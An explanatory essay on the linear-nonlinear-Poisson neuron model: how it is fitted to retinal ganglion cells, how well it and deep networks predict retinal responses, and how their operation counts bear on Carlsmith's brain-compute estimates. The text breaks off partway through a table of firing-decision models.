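# The linear-nonlinear-Poisson neuron model as evidence in brain-compute estimates

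## What the model says and how it is fitted to a neuron

The linear-nonlinear-Poisson (LNP) model describes mathematically how a nerve cell responds to a stimulus. It takes a weighted sum of the recent stimulus, passes that sum through a fixed curve to get a firing rate, and draws a random number of electrical pulses at that rate. Neuroscientists use it mostly for sensory cells, and models in this family predict some responses of the retina well. Because they do so with a few arithmetic steps, their success also bears on how much computing power it would take to match a brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, counts such models among many pieces of evidence that a fairly modest amount may be enough. To judge that inference, a reader has to know what the model takes as input and how experimenters fit it to a neuron.

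### Neurons, the retina and FLOP/s

A neuron is a cell specialised for sending and receiving signals. It receives most of its inputs on branching extensions called dendrites. When the voltage across its membrane reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs down a long fibre called the axon. At the end of the axon is a junction called a synapse, where the spike can release chemicals that cross a narrow gap and change the voltage of the next cell. A sequence of spikes from one neuron is called a spike train. The human brain has around 100 billion neurons.

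The retina is a sheet of tissue about half a millimetre thick at the back of the eye. It has three layers of cell bodies, with two layers of synapses between them. Light falls on the photoreceptors. *Facts and Figures Concerning the Human Retina* (Kolb, 2005) lists 110 to 125 million rods and 6.4 million cones. Photoreceptors drive bipolar and horizontal cells in the middle layer, and the signal then reaches amacrine cells and retinal ganglion cells. The axons of the ganglion cells form the optic nerve and carry the retina's output. Published counts of these axons range from about 565,000 to 1.2 million. On average there are roughly a hundred photoreceptors for each ganglion cell, but near the centre of gaze there are two ganglion cells for each cone.

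Brain-compute estimates measure computing power in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers written in the computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP/s does not measure memory or the speed at which data moves around a machine, and Carlsmith assumes that both are adequate.

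### From a stimulus to a spike count

The model divides time into short bins of length Δt, typically a few milliseconds. For each bin, a list of numbers, x, describes the recent stimulus, as far back as it can still affect the cell. In an example from *A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses* (Chichilnisky, 2001), a small display with 256 pixels and three colours, combined with a memory of 15 frames (200 milliseconds), gives a list of 256 × 3 × 15 = 11,520 numbers. Each number is a contrast, the difference from average brightness, so it can be negative.

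The model's first stage is linear. A second list of the same length, the filter k, holds one weight for every entry of x. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives one number, the drive:

g = k·x

The second stage applies a fixed curve f to the drive g, giving a firing rate f(g) in spikes per second. The curve can be flat at low drive, as for a cell with a threshold, and can level off at high drive. The third stage draws the spike count for the bin from a Poisson distribution with mean f(g)Δt. The Poisson distribution describes counts of events that occur independently at a known average rate.

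If the drive in some bin is g = 1.2 and the curve is f(g) = 10·exp(g), the rate is 10 × 3.32, or about 33 spikes per second. The expected count in a 10-millisecond bin is then 0.33. A Poisson variable with that mean is zero with probability exp(−0.33), so the cell stays silent 72% of the time. It fires once about 24% of the time and more than once about 4%. Showing the same stimulus again would give the same expected count but quite possibly a different number of spikes.

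The model makes two strong assumptions. The first is that the cell's response depends on the stimulus only through g, a single weighted sum of the numbers that describe the picture, even when there are thousands of them. The second is that past spikes don't affect the response. Real neurons violate the second assumption because a neuron cannot fire again for a moment after a spike (the refractory period). Chichilnisky concedes in a footnote that Poisson firing is strictly impossible in a real neuron, but defends it as a reasonable approximation when the refractory period is short compared with the bin.

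### Recovering the filter and the curve

Simoncelli, Paninski and colleagues (2004) explain in *Characterization of Neural Responses with Stochastic Stimuli* why an experimenter can't simply show a neuron every possible stimulus and count the spikes after each. The data needed grow exponentially with the number of values that describe a stimulus. Their example stimulus has eight pixels over six time steps, which makes 48 values. Even if each value could only be black or white, there would be some 280 trillion stimuli, and showing each of them once at a hundred a second would take about 90,000 years. The LNP model makes the problem tractable by reducing the 48 dimensions to one, the direction of k. The experimenter then has to find that direction and measure how the neuron's firing rate varies along it.

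Chichilnisky's method begins with white noise. On every frame, a computer draws the brightness of each pixel independently from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, so the screen looks like a randomly flickering checkerboard. Each stimulus can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one axis per brightness value. With Gaussian noise, arrows of equal length are equally likely, whichever way they point.

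While the noise plays, the experimenter records the cell's spikes and computes the spike-triggered average, the mean of the stimuli that preceded them. With n_t for the spike count in bin t and x_t for the stimulus just before it, the average is

a = Σ n_t x_t / Σ n_t

For one macaque ganglion cell, this gave a short film of a bright patch with a faint darker ring around it. The film was plain grey until about 200 milliseconds before the spike, which shows how far back the stimulus influenced the cell's firing.

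The average describes what tends to precede a spike, and under the model it also points in the same direction as k. This follows from symmetry. In a long recording, a approaches a sum over all possible stimuli, each weighted by its probability and by the firing rate it evokes. Take any stimulus x and reflect it across the line along which k points to get x*. The two stimuli have the same length, so the noise produces them equally often. They also have the same dot product with k, so they evoke the same rate and enter the sum with the same weight. Their parts perpendicular to k therefore cancel. If k is (1, 0), for example, the stimuli (0.5, 0.8) and (0.5, −0.8) both give g = 0.5, and they add up to (1, 0), which lies along k. Every stimulus has such a partner, so the whole sum lies along k.

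The length of k stays undetermined, but doubling every weight in k and halving the sensitivity of f leaves all predictions unchanged, so one can set k equal to a.

To recover f, the experimenter computes the drive for every bin of the recording, groups bins with nearly equal drive, and takes the mean spike count of each group. These means trace out f when plotted against the drive. For ganglion cells, Chichilnisky fitted the means with a smooth S-shaped function with three parameters: the maximum rate, the sensitivity to the drive, and a constant that sets the rate when there is no net stimulus. f was clearly nonlinear in the great majority of several hundred macaque and salamander cells, so a purely linear model would not have fit them.

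The symmetry argument also shows when the method fails. If f is symmetric, as in f(g) = g², a stimulus and its photographic negative evoke the same rate. White noise produces both equally often, so they cancel, and the average stimulus before a spike is zero even though the cell responds vigorously. This happens with complex cells in the primary visual cortex, whose standard model adds the squared outputs of two filters. Simoncelli and colleagues describe a remedy that looks for directions in which the stimuli before spikes differ from all stimuli in their spread rather than their mean.

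Stimuli without the required symmetry cause a different failure. In natural scenes, neighbouring points tend to be similarly bright. A pixel that has no effect on the cell will therefore often be bright when a neighbour that does affect the cell is bright, so it will appear in the average. If the stimuli are correlated but still Gaussian, a standard correction removes the correlations and restores the result. Natural images are far from Gaussian, and the correction does not fix that, so the simple method is most reliable with artificial stimuli. Simoncelli and colleagues stress that with an unsuitable stimulus distribution, the estimate does not converge on the right answer however much data one collects. Even black-and-white noise, which many laboratories prefer for its high contrast, violates the symmetry condition. This usually does little damage when the photoreceptors blur many frames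 together, because a sum of many such draws is close to Gaussian.

### A first check on ganglion cells

A filter with thousands of adjustable weights can fit the noise in one recording and predict the next one badly, so a fair test needs data that weren't used to fit it. *Statistical analysis of neural data* (Paninski, 2013) demonstrates the problem with curves fitted to 50 noisy points. As the curves get more flexible, the error on those points keeps falling, but the error on new points eventually rises.

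Chichilnisky fitted the model to a macaque ganglion cell using a uniform field that flickered at random, and then played the cell a new 20-second flicker 25 times. The model predicted the spike counts on the tenth run almost as well as the average of the cell's previous nine runs did. The root-mean-square error was 0.384 spikes per 15-millisecond bin for the model and 0.382 for the nine-run average.

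Matching the average of nine runs is impressive for so simple a formula, but it is less demanding than it sounds. Much of the error in both figures is random variation from run to run, which no prediction from the stimulus can remove, and an average of nine runs is itself a rough estimate of the true rate. For a second cell, the model did about as well as the average of ten repeats, but with more repeats the error of the average settled at 0.465, compared with 0.499 for the model. The model's squared error was therefore about 15% larger. Across 25 cells from three macaque retinas and 12 from one salamander retina, the model generally came close to the accuracy of repeated runs.

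The fresh flicker was also the same kind of stimulus used for fitting. Chichilnisky leaves open how well the model would predict responses to very different stimuli or at finer time resolution, and notes that it does not account for adaptation, the change in a cell's sensitivity as light level or contrast changes.

### Adding past spikes and neighbouring cells

The generalized linear model (GLM) drops the assumption that past spikes make no difference. Statisticians use the name for a broad class that includes the LNP model itself; here it means the version that Pillow, Shlens and colleagues (2008), in *Spatio-temporal correlations and visual signalling in a complete neuronal population*, applied to a patch of macaque retina. The firing rate of a cell at time t is

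λ(t) = exp(k·x + h·y + Σ l_i·y_i + μ)

The term k·x is the drive from the stimulus, as before. The list y holds the cell's own recent spikes, and the post-spike filter h weights them. Each list y_i holds the recent spikes of neighbour i, and the coupling filter l_i weights them. The constant μ sets the baseline rate. Without h and the coupling filters, the formula is an LNP model with an exponential curve.

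Because the exponential of a sum is a product, every term multiplies the rate. The cell in the worked example has a rate of 33 spikes per second. If it has just fired and h·y is −3, its rate drops by a factor of 20, to under 2 spikes per second, which reproduces the refractory period. The post-spike filter can also produce bursts and some forms of adaptation. If a neighbour's spike contributes +1.1, the rate triples from 33 to about 100. Pillow and colleagues found a similar brief tripling in an example cell after neighbours of the same type spiked. *Probabilistic Encoding Models for Multivariate Neural Data* (2019) notes that coupling filters cannot express correlations with no delay, because they act only on spikes that have already occurred.

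Spike-triggered averaging does not supply all these filters, so experimenters fit the GLM by maximum likelihood: they look for the parameters under which the recorded spikes were most probable. For spikes at times t_i, the logarithm of that probability is, up to a constant,

L = Σ log λ(t_i) − ∫ λ(t) dt

The first part rewards a high predicted rate at the moments when the cell fired. The second penalizes a high predicted rate over the whole recording, so the fit cannot succeed by predicting a high rate throughout.

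When f is exponential, L has no minor peaks where a computer climbing towards higher L could get stuck, even with many parameters. The logarithm of λ is the sum inside the exponential, which is linear in the parameters, so the first part of L is linear too. The second part subtracts exponentials of linear functions, which curve upwards, so L curves downwards everywhere and cannot have minor peaks. Paninski (2004), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of cascade point-process neural encoding models*, proved this for any curve f that is convex (it never bends downwards) and whose logarithm is concave (it never bends upwards). These conditions exclude symmetric curves and curves that level off, such as the S-shaped function that Chichilnisky fitted. When f is exponential and the stimuli are Gaussian, the maximum-likelihood filter matches the spike-triggered average corrected for correlations, given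 enough data.

The guarantee holds for filters whose entries can vary freely. To save parameters, Pillow and colleagues built their 750-entry stimulus filter from products of spatial and temporal profiles, which took 70 numbers in all. For such products, L need not curve downwards in every direction. More importantly for the compute argument, a single peak only means that the computer finds the best member of the family, which may still describe the cell poorly.

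### Light to spikes, or synapses to spikes

For a retinal ganglion cell, the LNP model describes how spiking depends on light on a screen, not what the cell does with its own inputs. The list x describes the light, but the cell receives chemical signals from bipolar and amacrine cells, which depend in turn on the photoreceptors and horizontal cells. The filter k therefore summarises everything between the screen and the spike: the response of the photoreceptors, the processing in two layers of synapses, and whatever the ganglion cell's own dendrites add. Pillow and colleagues call their model "strictly phenomenological" and compare its stimulus filter only loosely to light integration in the outer retina together with passive filtering in the dendrites. Their coupling filters need not correspond to physical connections either, since two cells that share a noisy input will also appear coupled.

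*Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes* (2024) compared two models of ganglion cells in marmoset and mouse retinas. One used the single filter that white noise yields, and the other combined many smaller subunits, each with its own nonlinearity. The single filter roughly matched the union of the subunits. For most cell types, the subunit model predicted responses to natural videos better because it reproduced peaks that the single-filter model missed.

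A good light-to-spike fit suggests that a model needing little computation can summarize the response of a whole stretch of circuit rather than one neuron, perhaps covering a hundred photoreceptors and the cells between them and the recorded neuron. But the fit doesn't measure how a single neuron combines its synaptic inputs, and brain estimates that add up computation neuron by neuron need a figure for that. A circuit can have a simple overall response to flickering noise while the cells inside it do complicated things that average out or that the noise never triggers.

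The same equations can describe a single cell if x is something that enters the cell. Paninski fitted them to a neuron in a slice of rat cortex, using a randomly varying injected current as the input. The plain LNP model predicted the spike times much less precisely than a version with a leaky membrane voltage and a current after each spike. Both are current-to-spike models, because the injected current bypasses the synapses. To fit a synapse-to-spike model, one would have to know which synapses were active, where on the dendrites and when, and how the cell responded. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith in an interview that there is not yet a reliable way to measure the relationship between synaptic input and spikes.

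## Testing the model against real retinal responses

A model that predicts spikes from light supports a claim about computing power only if its predictions are close to the signals the retina sends to the brain. Chichilnisky's model did well on uniform light that flickered at random. Researchers have since tried finer patterns and natural scenes, with conflicting results. Comparing these results requires knowing what the scores mean.

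### How researchers score a prediction

Experimenters usually show the retina the test stimulus many times and average the spike trains into a firing rate that varies over time. A common score is the correlation r between this recorded rate and the predicted one. r is 1 if the two rates rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Correlation ignores scale, so a model that predicts twice the recorded rate in every time bin still scores 1.

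Random variation between repeats limits how high r can go. Suppose the response in each bin is the sum of a part that repeats, with variance S, and noise that is independent from one repeat to the next, with variance N. Two repeats then correlate at

ρ = S / (S + N)

which is also the share of the variance that is explainable. A perfect model would predict the repeating part exactly, and its correlation with a single repeat would be √ρ. A model with correlation r accounts for r² of the total variance, and therefore for r²/ρ of the explainable variance.

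If responses to repeats of the stimulus were identical, a model that scores r = 0.7 would account for 49% of the variance it could have predicted. If those responses correlate at only 0.8, the best possible score is 0.89, and the model accounts for 0.49/0.8, or 61%, of the predictable variance. If they correlate at 0.5, it accounts for 98%. Averaging over more repeats reduces the noise and raises the best possible score, so scores from experiments with different numbers of repeats aren't directly comparable.

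Some researchers divide r by ρ instead. The model with r = 0.7 and ρ = 0.8 then scores 88%, which looks much closer to perfect than 61%. But a perfect model would score 112% on this scale, because it has no noise of its own and so agrees with a repeat better than another repeat does.

Information per spike measures how much more probable a model makes the exact spike times in new data than a baseline does, usually a model that fires at the cell's constant mean rate. The score is the difference between the two models' base-2 log-probabilities, divided by the number of spikes. If the model gets the mean rate right, the score equals the average of log₂(λ/λ̄) over the recorded spikes, where λ is the predicted rate at the spike and λ̄ is the mean rate. Such a model scores 2 bits per spike if it predicts four times the mean rate whenever the cell fires. Unlike correlation, this measure penalizes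 a model whose predicted rates are wrong by a constant factor.

### Parasol cells under white noise

Pillow and colleagues recorded from an isolated piece of macaque retina from outside the centre of gaze. They analysed only parasol cells, one of the main classes of primate ganglion cell. Of the 27 cells, 11 were ON cells, which respond to increases in light, and 16 were OFF cells, which respond to decreases. A cell's receptive field is the part of the image where light affects its firing. The receptive fields of each type covered a small region of the image without gaps, so the recording included every parasol cell in that region.

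The stimulus was black-and-white noise that changed 120 times a second. The researchers fitted their GLM to seven minutes of responses, then tested it on another five minutes of responses and on responses to a new 10-second sequence that they showed 200 times. They also fitted an uncoupled version, without the coupling filters.

The coupled and uncoupled models both captured 80–95% of the variance in the average firing rate for 26 of the 27 cells, with almost no difference between them. An average over so many repeats contains little noise, so these figures are probably close to the share of explainable variance the models captured.

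Coupling made a large difference to the timing of spikes across cells. Neighbouring cells of the same type often fired almost simultaneously, and the coupled model reproduced the correlations for all 351 pairs. The uncoupled model missed the sharp peaks of synchrony. These peaks also vanished when the researchers compared one cell's response on one repeat with another cell's response on a different repeat, so they came from noise the cells shared rather than from the stimulus. A neighbour's spikes therefore reflect the noise on that particular repeat, and using them gave the coupled model 8% more information per spike. On nearly every repeat, the coupled model predicted a cell's spikes better than the cell's own average response did, and that average is the best prediction possible from the stimulus alone.

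The researchers then used the model to reconstruct the stimulus from the spikes. For each 150-millisecond stretch of flicker at one pixel, a Bayesian decoder averaged all possible stimuli, weighting each by its prior probability and by the probability the model assigned to the recorded spikes given that stimulus. They calculated a signal-to-noise ratio from the reconstruction's error, and the logarithm of this ratio estimates how much information about the stimulus the reconstruction preserved.

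Decoding with the coupled model recovered 20% more information than decoding with the uncoupled model, and 40% more than the best linear decoder. Decoding with an LNP model recovered 6% less than decoding with the uncoupled model.

These gains come from decoding the same recorded spikes in different ways. The 20% is what a decoder loses by treating the cells as independent when they are not. It does not mean that the coupled model predicts firing rates 20% better, or that the retina would send 20% less information if its cells were independent. The gain also depends on how many cells the decoder sees, and for isolated pairs from the same recording it was at most 10%. Pillow and colleagues add that decoding measures the information available in the spikes but doesn't show whether the brain uses it. If the brain does use it, an artificial retina made of independent LNP models would fall short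 of a real one even if its average firing rates were nearly perfect.

### Natural scenes

Results for natural scenes are much less uniform. In one favourable study, *A Virtual Retina for Studying Population Coding*, Bomash and colleagues (2013) recorded 492 mouse ganglion cells and fitted an LN model to each, using white noise and some natural scenes. They tested the models on the remaining scenes and on drifting stripes, which differ statistically from anything in the fitting data. Researchers commonly cite this study and Nirenberg and Pandarinath (2012) as evidence that a linear receptive field is enough to describe how the retina encodes natural stimuli.

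Heitman and colleagues (2016) reached the opposite conclusion for macaque parasol cells. GLMs that accurately predicted responses to white noise did poorly on natural images with simulated eye movements, even when fitted to such images.

The salamander results are starker. In their 2016 talk *Convolutional neural network models of the first stages in biological vision*, McIntosh, Maheswaranathan and colleagues showed an LN prediction of one ganglion cell's response to natural scenes that correlated with the recording at only 0.2. Their alternative was a convolutional neural network (CNN), which applies the same small filters at every position in an image, passes the results through a threshold, and feeds them to further layers. Their 2016 poster, *Convolutional Neural Network Models of the Retina*, reported that a CNN fitted to eight minutes of data predicted new responses better than an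 LN model fitted to an hour.

Some of that gap comes from the difficulty of fitting the model rather than from its form. The full LN filter for this stimulus had about 100,000 free weights, and the poster describes LN models as more prone to overfitting than CNNs. A smoother filter with fewer parameters might have done better.

*Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes* (Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues, 2023) gave the full account. The researchers showed salamander retinas 50 minutes of photographs that changed every second and jittered in between to mimic small eye movements. A three-layer CNN predicted the average response to a separate 60-second sequence substantially better than LN models or GLMs did. Its predictions matched the response almost as closely as different sets of repeats matched each other. The CNN also did better than the other models on white noise.

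Although the researchers fitted the network only to ganglion cells, its internal units also responded like bipolar and amacrine cells, which lie in the middle of the retina. The units' responses matched recordings from these cells in other retinas about as well as the most similar recorded cells matched one another.

Stephen Baccus, who led this work, said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus* (2020) that the network's correlation with the retina's response was 85–90% as high as the correlation between repeats. A perfect model would score above 100% on this ratio, r/ρ. If repeats agreed at 0.8, and each comparison used the same number of repeats, 85–90% would correspond to roughly 58–65% of the explainable variance. That is a good result, but it leaves more unexplained than "85–90%" suggests. Maheswaranathan and colleagues had only 5 to 10 test repeats and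 acknowledge that the limit would rise with more.

For primates, Batty and colleagues (2017), in *Multilayer Recurrent Network Models of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cell Responses*, used recurrent networks, in which activity at one moment feeds into the next. The networks predicted responses well from surprisingly little data. They also built a hybrid of a GLM and a recurrent network, with separate spatial and temporal parts, to find out which aspects of retinal processing the recurrent networks captured better.

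### Do the differences in method explain the disagreement?

Differences in stimuli and cells explain much of the gap between the classic successes of these models and their poorer results on salamander ganglion cells. Maheswaranathan and colleagues point out that the classic successes used undemanding patterns. LN models predict responses to uniform light at a fixed contrast, and GLMs predict responses to small patches of noise made of fairly large squares. Salamander ganglion cells also add up light across space in a strongly nonlinear way, which makes them a hard case for an LN model.

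Karamanlis and Gollisch (2021), in *Nonlinear Spatial Integration Underlies the Diversity of Retinal Ganglion Cell Responses*, flashed natural photographs at several hundred mouse ganglion cells and found that LN performance also varied strongly from cell to cell within one species. Favourable and unfavourable results from different sets of cells can therefore both be right. Karamanlis, Schreyer and Gollisch (2022), in *Retinal encoding of natural scenes*, put the number of mouse ganglion cell types at roughly 40, and success with the two parasol types of the macaque is weak evidence about how the model performs on other types.

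A marmoset experiment separates the effects of cell type and stimulus. In *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells*, Sridhar, Vystrčilová and colleagues (2026) compared an LN model with a "spatial contrast" model that has one extra input, the spread of brightness values inside the receptive field. The table gives the average ratio of the spatial contrast model's correlation to the LN model's, so 1.00 means the extra input did not improve the result.

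| Cell type | White noise | Natural movie |
|---|---|---|
| OFF midget | 1.09 | 1.00 |
| OFF parasol | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| ON parasol | 1.17 | 1.06 |
| Large OFF | 1.41 | 1.32 |

For midget cells, the LN model had no disadvantage on the movie. For the large OFF cells, which probably include several types, it had a large disadvantage on both stimuli. More surprisingly, its disadvantage was smaller on the movie than on white noise for every cell type. Sridhar and colleagues suggest that a midget cell's receptive field is so small that natural scenes contain little structure inside it, whereas white noise contains plenty.

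So natural scenes are not automatically harder for an LN model than artificial ones. The difficulty seems to depend on how much detail falls within the receptive field and how nonlinearly the cell adds it up. The ratios are limited evidence, because if both models miss the same feature of the response, the ratio stays near 1 however badly they do.

### Why the simple models fail

The LN model's best understood failure comes from nonlinear subunits. A ganglion cell collects signals from many bipolar cells, each covering a small part of the ganglion cell's receptive field. The synapse between them can rectify, passing on increases in a bipolar cell's signal but not decreases. An LN model adds up the light across the receptive field and then applies one nonlinear curve to the total, whereas the retina applies a curve to each bipolar cell's signal before adding the results.

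Suppose a cell has two subunits, each covering half of the receptive field. If the left half brightens by 1 unit and the right half darkens by 1, the linear sum is 1 − 1 = 0, so the LN model predicts no change in firing. The rectified sum is 1 + 0 = 1, so the real cell fires. Swapping the halves gives the same two sums, so the cell fires at every reversal of a striped pattern. The LN model can't reproduce this with any output curve, because the input to the curve is 0 for both the reversing pattern and a blank grey screen. But if both halves brighten by 0.5, the linear and rectified sums are both 1. A stimulus of large uniform squares mostly produces cases like this one, which is why an LN model looks more accurate when tested with it.

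Meister (2025) argues in *The Standard Model of the Retina* that rectified subunits account for a wide range of retinal behaviour once one adjusts the weights and adds inhibition from amacrine cells where needed. Examples include sensitivity to fine texture, to approaching objects and to objects that move differently from their background. He thinks most of these phenomena can be explained by treating each cell as a single point, without modelling its dendrites in detail. This matters for the compute argument because it suggests that a single LN stage is too simple, but a network of LN stages may be enough.

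Adaptation is a separate problem, because an LN model's filter and curve are fixed. Adaptation in photoreceptors alone can change sensitivity by many orders of magnitude. When contrast rises, ganglion cells respond faster and become less sensitive. Fitting a new LN model at each light level or contrast hides the problem, because no single model is tested across a change in conditions.

Natural scenes mix bright and dark regions, so transitions between them occur repeatedly. Raval, Oaks-Leaf and colleagues (2026), in *Origin and functional impact of early nonlinearities in primate retina*, traced part of the failure of linear models to two nonlinear mechanisms in the outer retina, before the signal reaches the ganglion cells, and found that both contribute significantly to responses to natural stimuli. The linear filter also depends on the stimulus, so a filter measured with white noise is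 slightly wrong for a natural scene. *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli* (2026) compared four primate cell types under white noise and natural stimuli. Under natural stimuli, midget cells had larger receptive field centres and stronger surrounds, while the other types had only stronger surrounds.

Adaptation and subunits can also interact. Yu, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptation in cone photoreceptors contributes to an unexpected insensitivity*, found that macaque ON parasol cells are surprisingly insensitive to spatial structure in natural images, although they respond nonlinearly to other patterns. Sridhar and colleagues, however, found that marmoset ON parasol cells are particularly sensitive to spatial contrast in natural movies. The difference could lie in the species or the stimuli, so it would be a mistake to treat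 "natural scenes" as a single test.

LNP models have two further problems that a correlation with the average firing rate doesn't detect, so a model can score well on that measure and still produce unrealistic spikes. First, real spike trains are often more regular than a Poisson process allows. A Poisson count with a mean of 5 has a standard deviation of 2.2, so a cell that fires four to six spikes every time would be far more reliable than its LNP model. Second, separate LNP models can't reproduce the shared noise that makes neighbouring parasol cells fire together, even if the models share a stimulus. The GLM corrects much of both problems with post-spike and coupling filters.

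### The present standing of the models

The 2025 review *Retinal processing of natural scenes* reports that deep networks currently predict retinal responses best. It says two layers are often enough for flashed photographs, but moving natural scenes seem to need at least three. Such networks are harder to interpret than simpler models. *Convolutional neural network models of the primate retina reveal adaptation* (Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues, 2024) compares LN models and CNNs on both white noise and natural movies, and uses the networks to study how the retina adjusts to the statistics of a scene.

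Greater detail doesn't guarantee better predictions, however. Sridhar and colleagues also fitted subunit models to their white-noise recordings, and the spatial contrast model outperformed them for most cells, even though it has only four free parameters once the filters are known. The subunit models did relatively better for parasol cells with more recorded spikes, so a shortage of data probably explains part of their weaker performance. A summary of a nonlinearity that needs little compute can therefore outperform a more detailed model, but this may only mean that the experiment was too short to fit the detailed model.

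The best networks also have gaps. The network of Maheswaranathan and colleagues reproduced several effects that it was not fitted to, including a burst of firing when a moving bar reverses direction and a response to a missing flash in a regular sequence. But it used only the preceding 400 milliseconds of input, so it could not capture slower adaptation. Baccus told Open Philanthropy that his laboratory had not yet checked whether the model reproduced correlations between cells, and had not really tested it in dim light or with rapid changes between bright and dim. He still thought that fairly small networks of this type, scaled up to the whole retina, would probably be adequate.

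### The hidden tiger

Baccus also objected to the scores themselves. Missing a tiger hiding in the bushes matters a great deal to the animal, but it may account for only a tiny part of the correlation between a model's output and the real response.

A rough calculation shows how little a model's score drops when it misses the cell's response to the tiger. Suppose the cell's firing rate varies over a 60-second test with a standard deviation of 10 spikes per second, and the tiger adds 30 spikes per second for a tenth of a second. A model that misses this burst but is otherwise perfect has a mean squared error of 30² × 0.1/60, or 1.5, against a total variance of 100, so it still explains 98.5% of the variance. If the test sequence contains no tiger, this failure doesn't lower the score.

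Baccus did expect researchers to agree that a model would capture all the information the retina sends to the brain if it matched both the reliability of individual cells and all the correlations between them. The objection applies to models that don't meet this standard, and no current model does. The brain may ignore the part of the response that these models leave unexplained, or that part may be what an animal needs most. An average over a test sequence can't show which is true.

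Tests on chosen stimuli, such as the reversing bar, are a partial answer because they check particular signals that might be useful to an animal. These tests are harder to design when the signal is spread over many cells. Mice flee from a dark shape that expands overhead, as an approaching bird of prey would, and some of their ganglion cells respond to such shapes. But Meister notes that these cells also respond to many harmless stimuli, so the mouse probably recognises the threat by combining several types of ganglion cell. To check that a model preserves the information the mouse needs, an experimenter would have to test those types together and score whether their combined responses still distinguish the threat from a harmless shadow.

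## Counting the model's operations, and its place in Carlsmith's report

The amount of computing an LN model needs depends mostly on how much of the stimulus its filter covers. Baccus's three-layer retinal network, used here as a test case, takes an input of 50 × 50 pixels at 40 time points, in 10-millisecond bins. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus, January 22, 2020* gives the network's operation count layer by layer. The LN counts below come from multiplying these input dimensions and are not published estimates.

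### One LN cell

The filter k holds one weight for each of the 50 × 50 × 40 = 100,000 stimulus values. Computing k·x takes 100,000 multiplications and almost as many additions, or about 200,000 FLOP per bin. With 100 bins per second, that makes 2 × 10⁷ FLOP/s. If the curve and the Poisson draw each took 10 operations per bin, together they would add only 0.01% to the total.

The cost falls sharply if the filter is separable into space and time, so that the weight for pixel p at delay d is a product s_p·τ_d. The drive is then

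g = Σ_d τ_d (Σ_p s_p x_p,d)

The inner sum reduces a whole frame to one number, which stays the same as the frame gets older. A computer can therefore compute it once, when the frame arrives, using 2 × 2,500 = 5,000 FLOP, and store it. Weighting the last 40 stored numbers takes another 80 FLOP. The total is 5,080 FLOP per bin, or about 5 × 10⁵ FLOP/s, a fortieth of what the full filter requires. If the centre and surround of the receptive field have different time courses, the filter needs two such products and twice as many FLOP.

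The extra terms of a GLM also require little computation, because spikes are rare. Suppose a cell and 26 neighbours each fire 20 spikes per second, and every spike adds a 100-entry filter to the cell's upcoming drive. That makes 27 × 20 × 100 = 54,000 additions per second, about a tenth of the operations needed for the separable filter.

### A network that many cells share

The network's first layer has 8 channels of 36 × 36 units. Each unit applies a filter to a patch of 15 × 15 pixels over all 40 time points and then sets negative results to zero, so it is itself a small LN model. One unit takes 18,001 FLOP, and the 10,368 units together take 187 million per bin. The second layer adds 10.5 million. The last step, which combines the second layer's outputs into the firing rate of one ganglion cell, takes only 10,816 FLOP. The whole network needs 197 million FLOP per bin, or about 2 × 10¹⁰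 FLOP/s, a thousand times as many as the full LN filter needs.

Almost all of that computation is the same whichever ganglion cell the network predicts. Each additional cell adds only its own last step, about a million FLOP/s. Baccus said he could easily imagine one network predicting 676 cells, the number of positions in its second layer, or 2,500, the number of pixels. With 2,500 cells, the total rises only to 2.24 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

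| Model | FLOP per bin, per cell | FLOP/s per cell |
|---|---|---|
| LN, full filter | 200,000 | 2 × 10⁷ |
| LN, filter covering 15 × 15 pixels | 18,000 | 1.8 × 10⁶ |
| LN, separable filter | 5,080 | 5 × 10⁵ |
| Network, one cell | 197 million | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Network, 676 cells | 302,000 | 3 × 10⁷ |
| Network, 2,500 cells | 90,000 | 9 × 10⁶ |

At 2,500 cells, the full LN filter requires more than twice as many operations per cell as the network. The two require the same number at about 1,040 cells. An LN model has a shorter formula than a deep network and is easier to interpret, but it doesn't necessarily require fewer operations.

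The comparison favors the network. Many of the full filter's 100,000 weights may lie outside the cell's receptive field and contribute nothing. An LN model restricted to a 15 × 15 patch, or a separable one, needs less compute than even the widely shared network. The sharing is also hypothetical, since a typical experiment records 5 to 15 cells, which puts the network's compute nearer 2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per cell. The network's compute per cell varies about 2,000-fold with the number of cells sharing it, although each cell's prediction takes the same form. A figure for "FLOP/s per neuron" taken from such a model therefore means little without the number of cells that share the network.

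### The mechanistic method

Carlsmith arrives at his estimates by four methods. The mechanistic method adds up the cost of modelling the brain's signalling, and the functional method scales up from an artificial replacement for one part of the brain. The other two start from the brain's energy use and from how fast it moves information around. LN models matter mainly to the mechanistic method, which uses the sum

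total = synaptic transmission + firing decisions + learning + other signalling

For synaptic transmission, Carlsmith takes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. That gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arriving spikes per second in the whole brain. He allows one FLOP per arriving spike at the low end, and 100 at the high end to cover complications such as the way a synapse's effect rises and decays over time. The result is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

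This part of the estimate already includes the weighted sum in an LN model. If x described synapses instead of pixels, each entry would be 1 when a spike had just arrived and 0 otherwise. The sum would then add only the weights of synapses where a spike had just arrived, which takes one addition per spike. A neuron with 1,000 synapses that each receive one spike per second would need 1,000 additions per second. Computing the full sum every 10 milliseconds, including the zeros, would take 200,000 FLOP/s. Carlsmith assumes that a computer can skip the zeros. He calculates that if it had to update every synapse every millisecond, the starting figure would be 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which is at or above the top of his range.

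The firing decision is what the neuron does with its summed input. Carlsmith costs several models of it for 10¹¹ neurons, including these three:

| Model of the firing decision | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, every 10 ms | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich model, every 1 ms | 13,000 | about 10¹⁵ |
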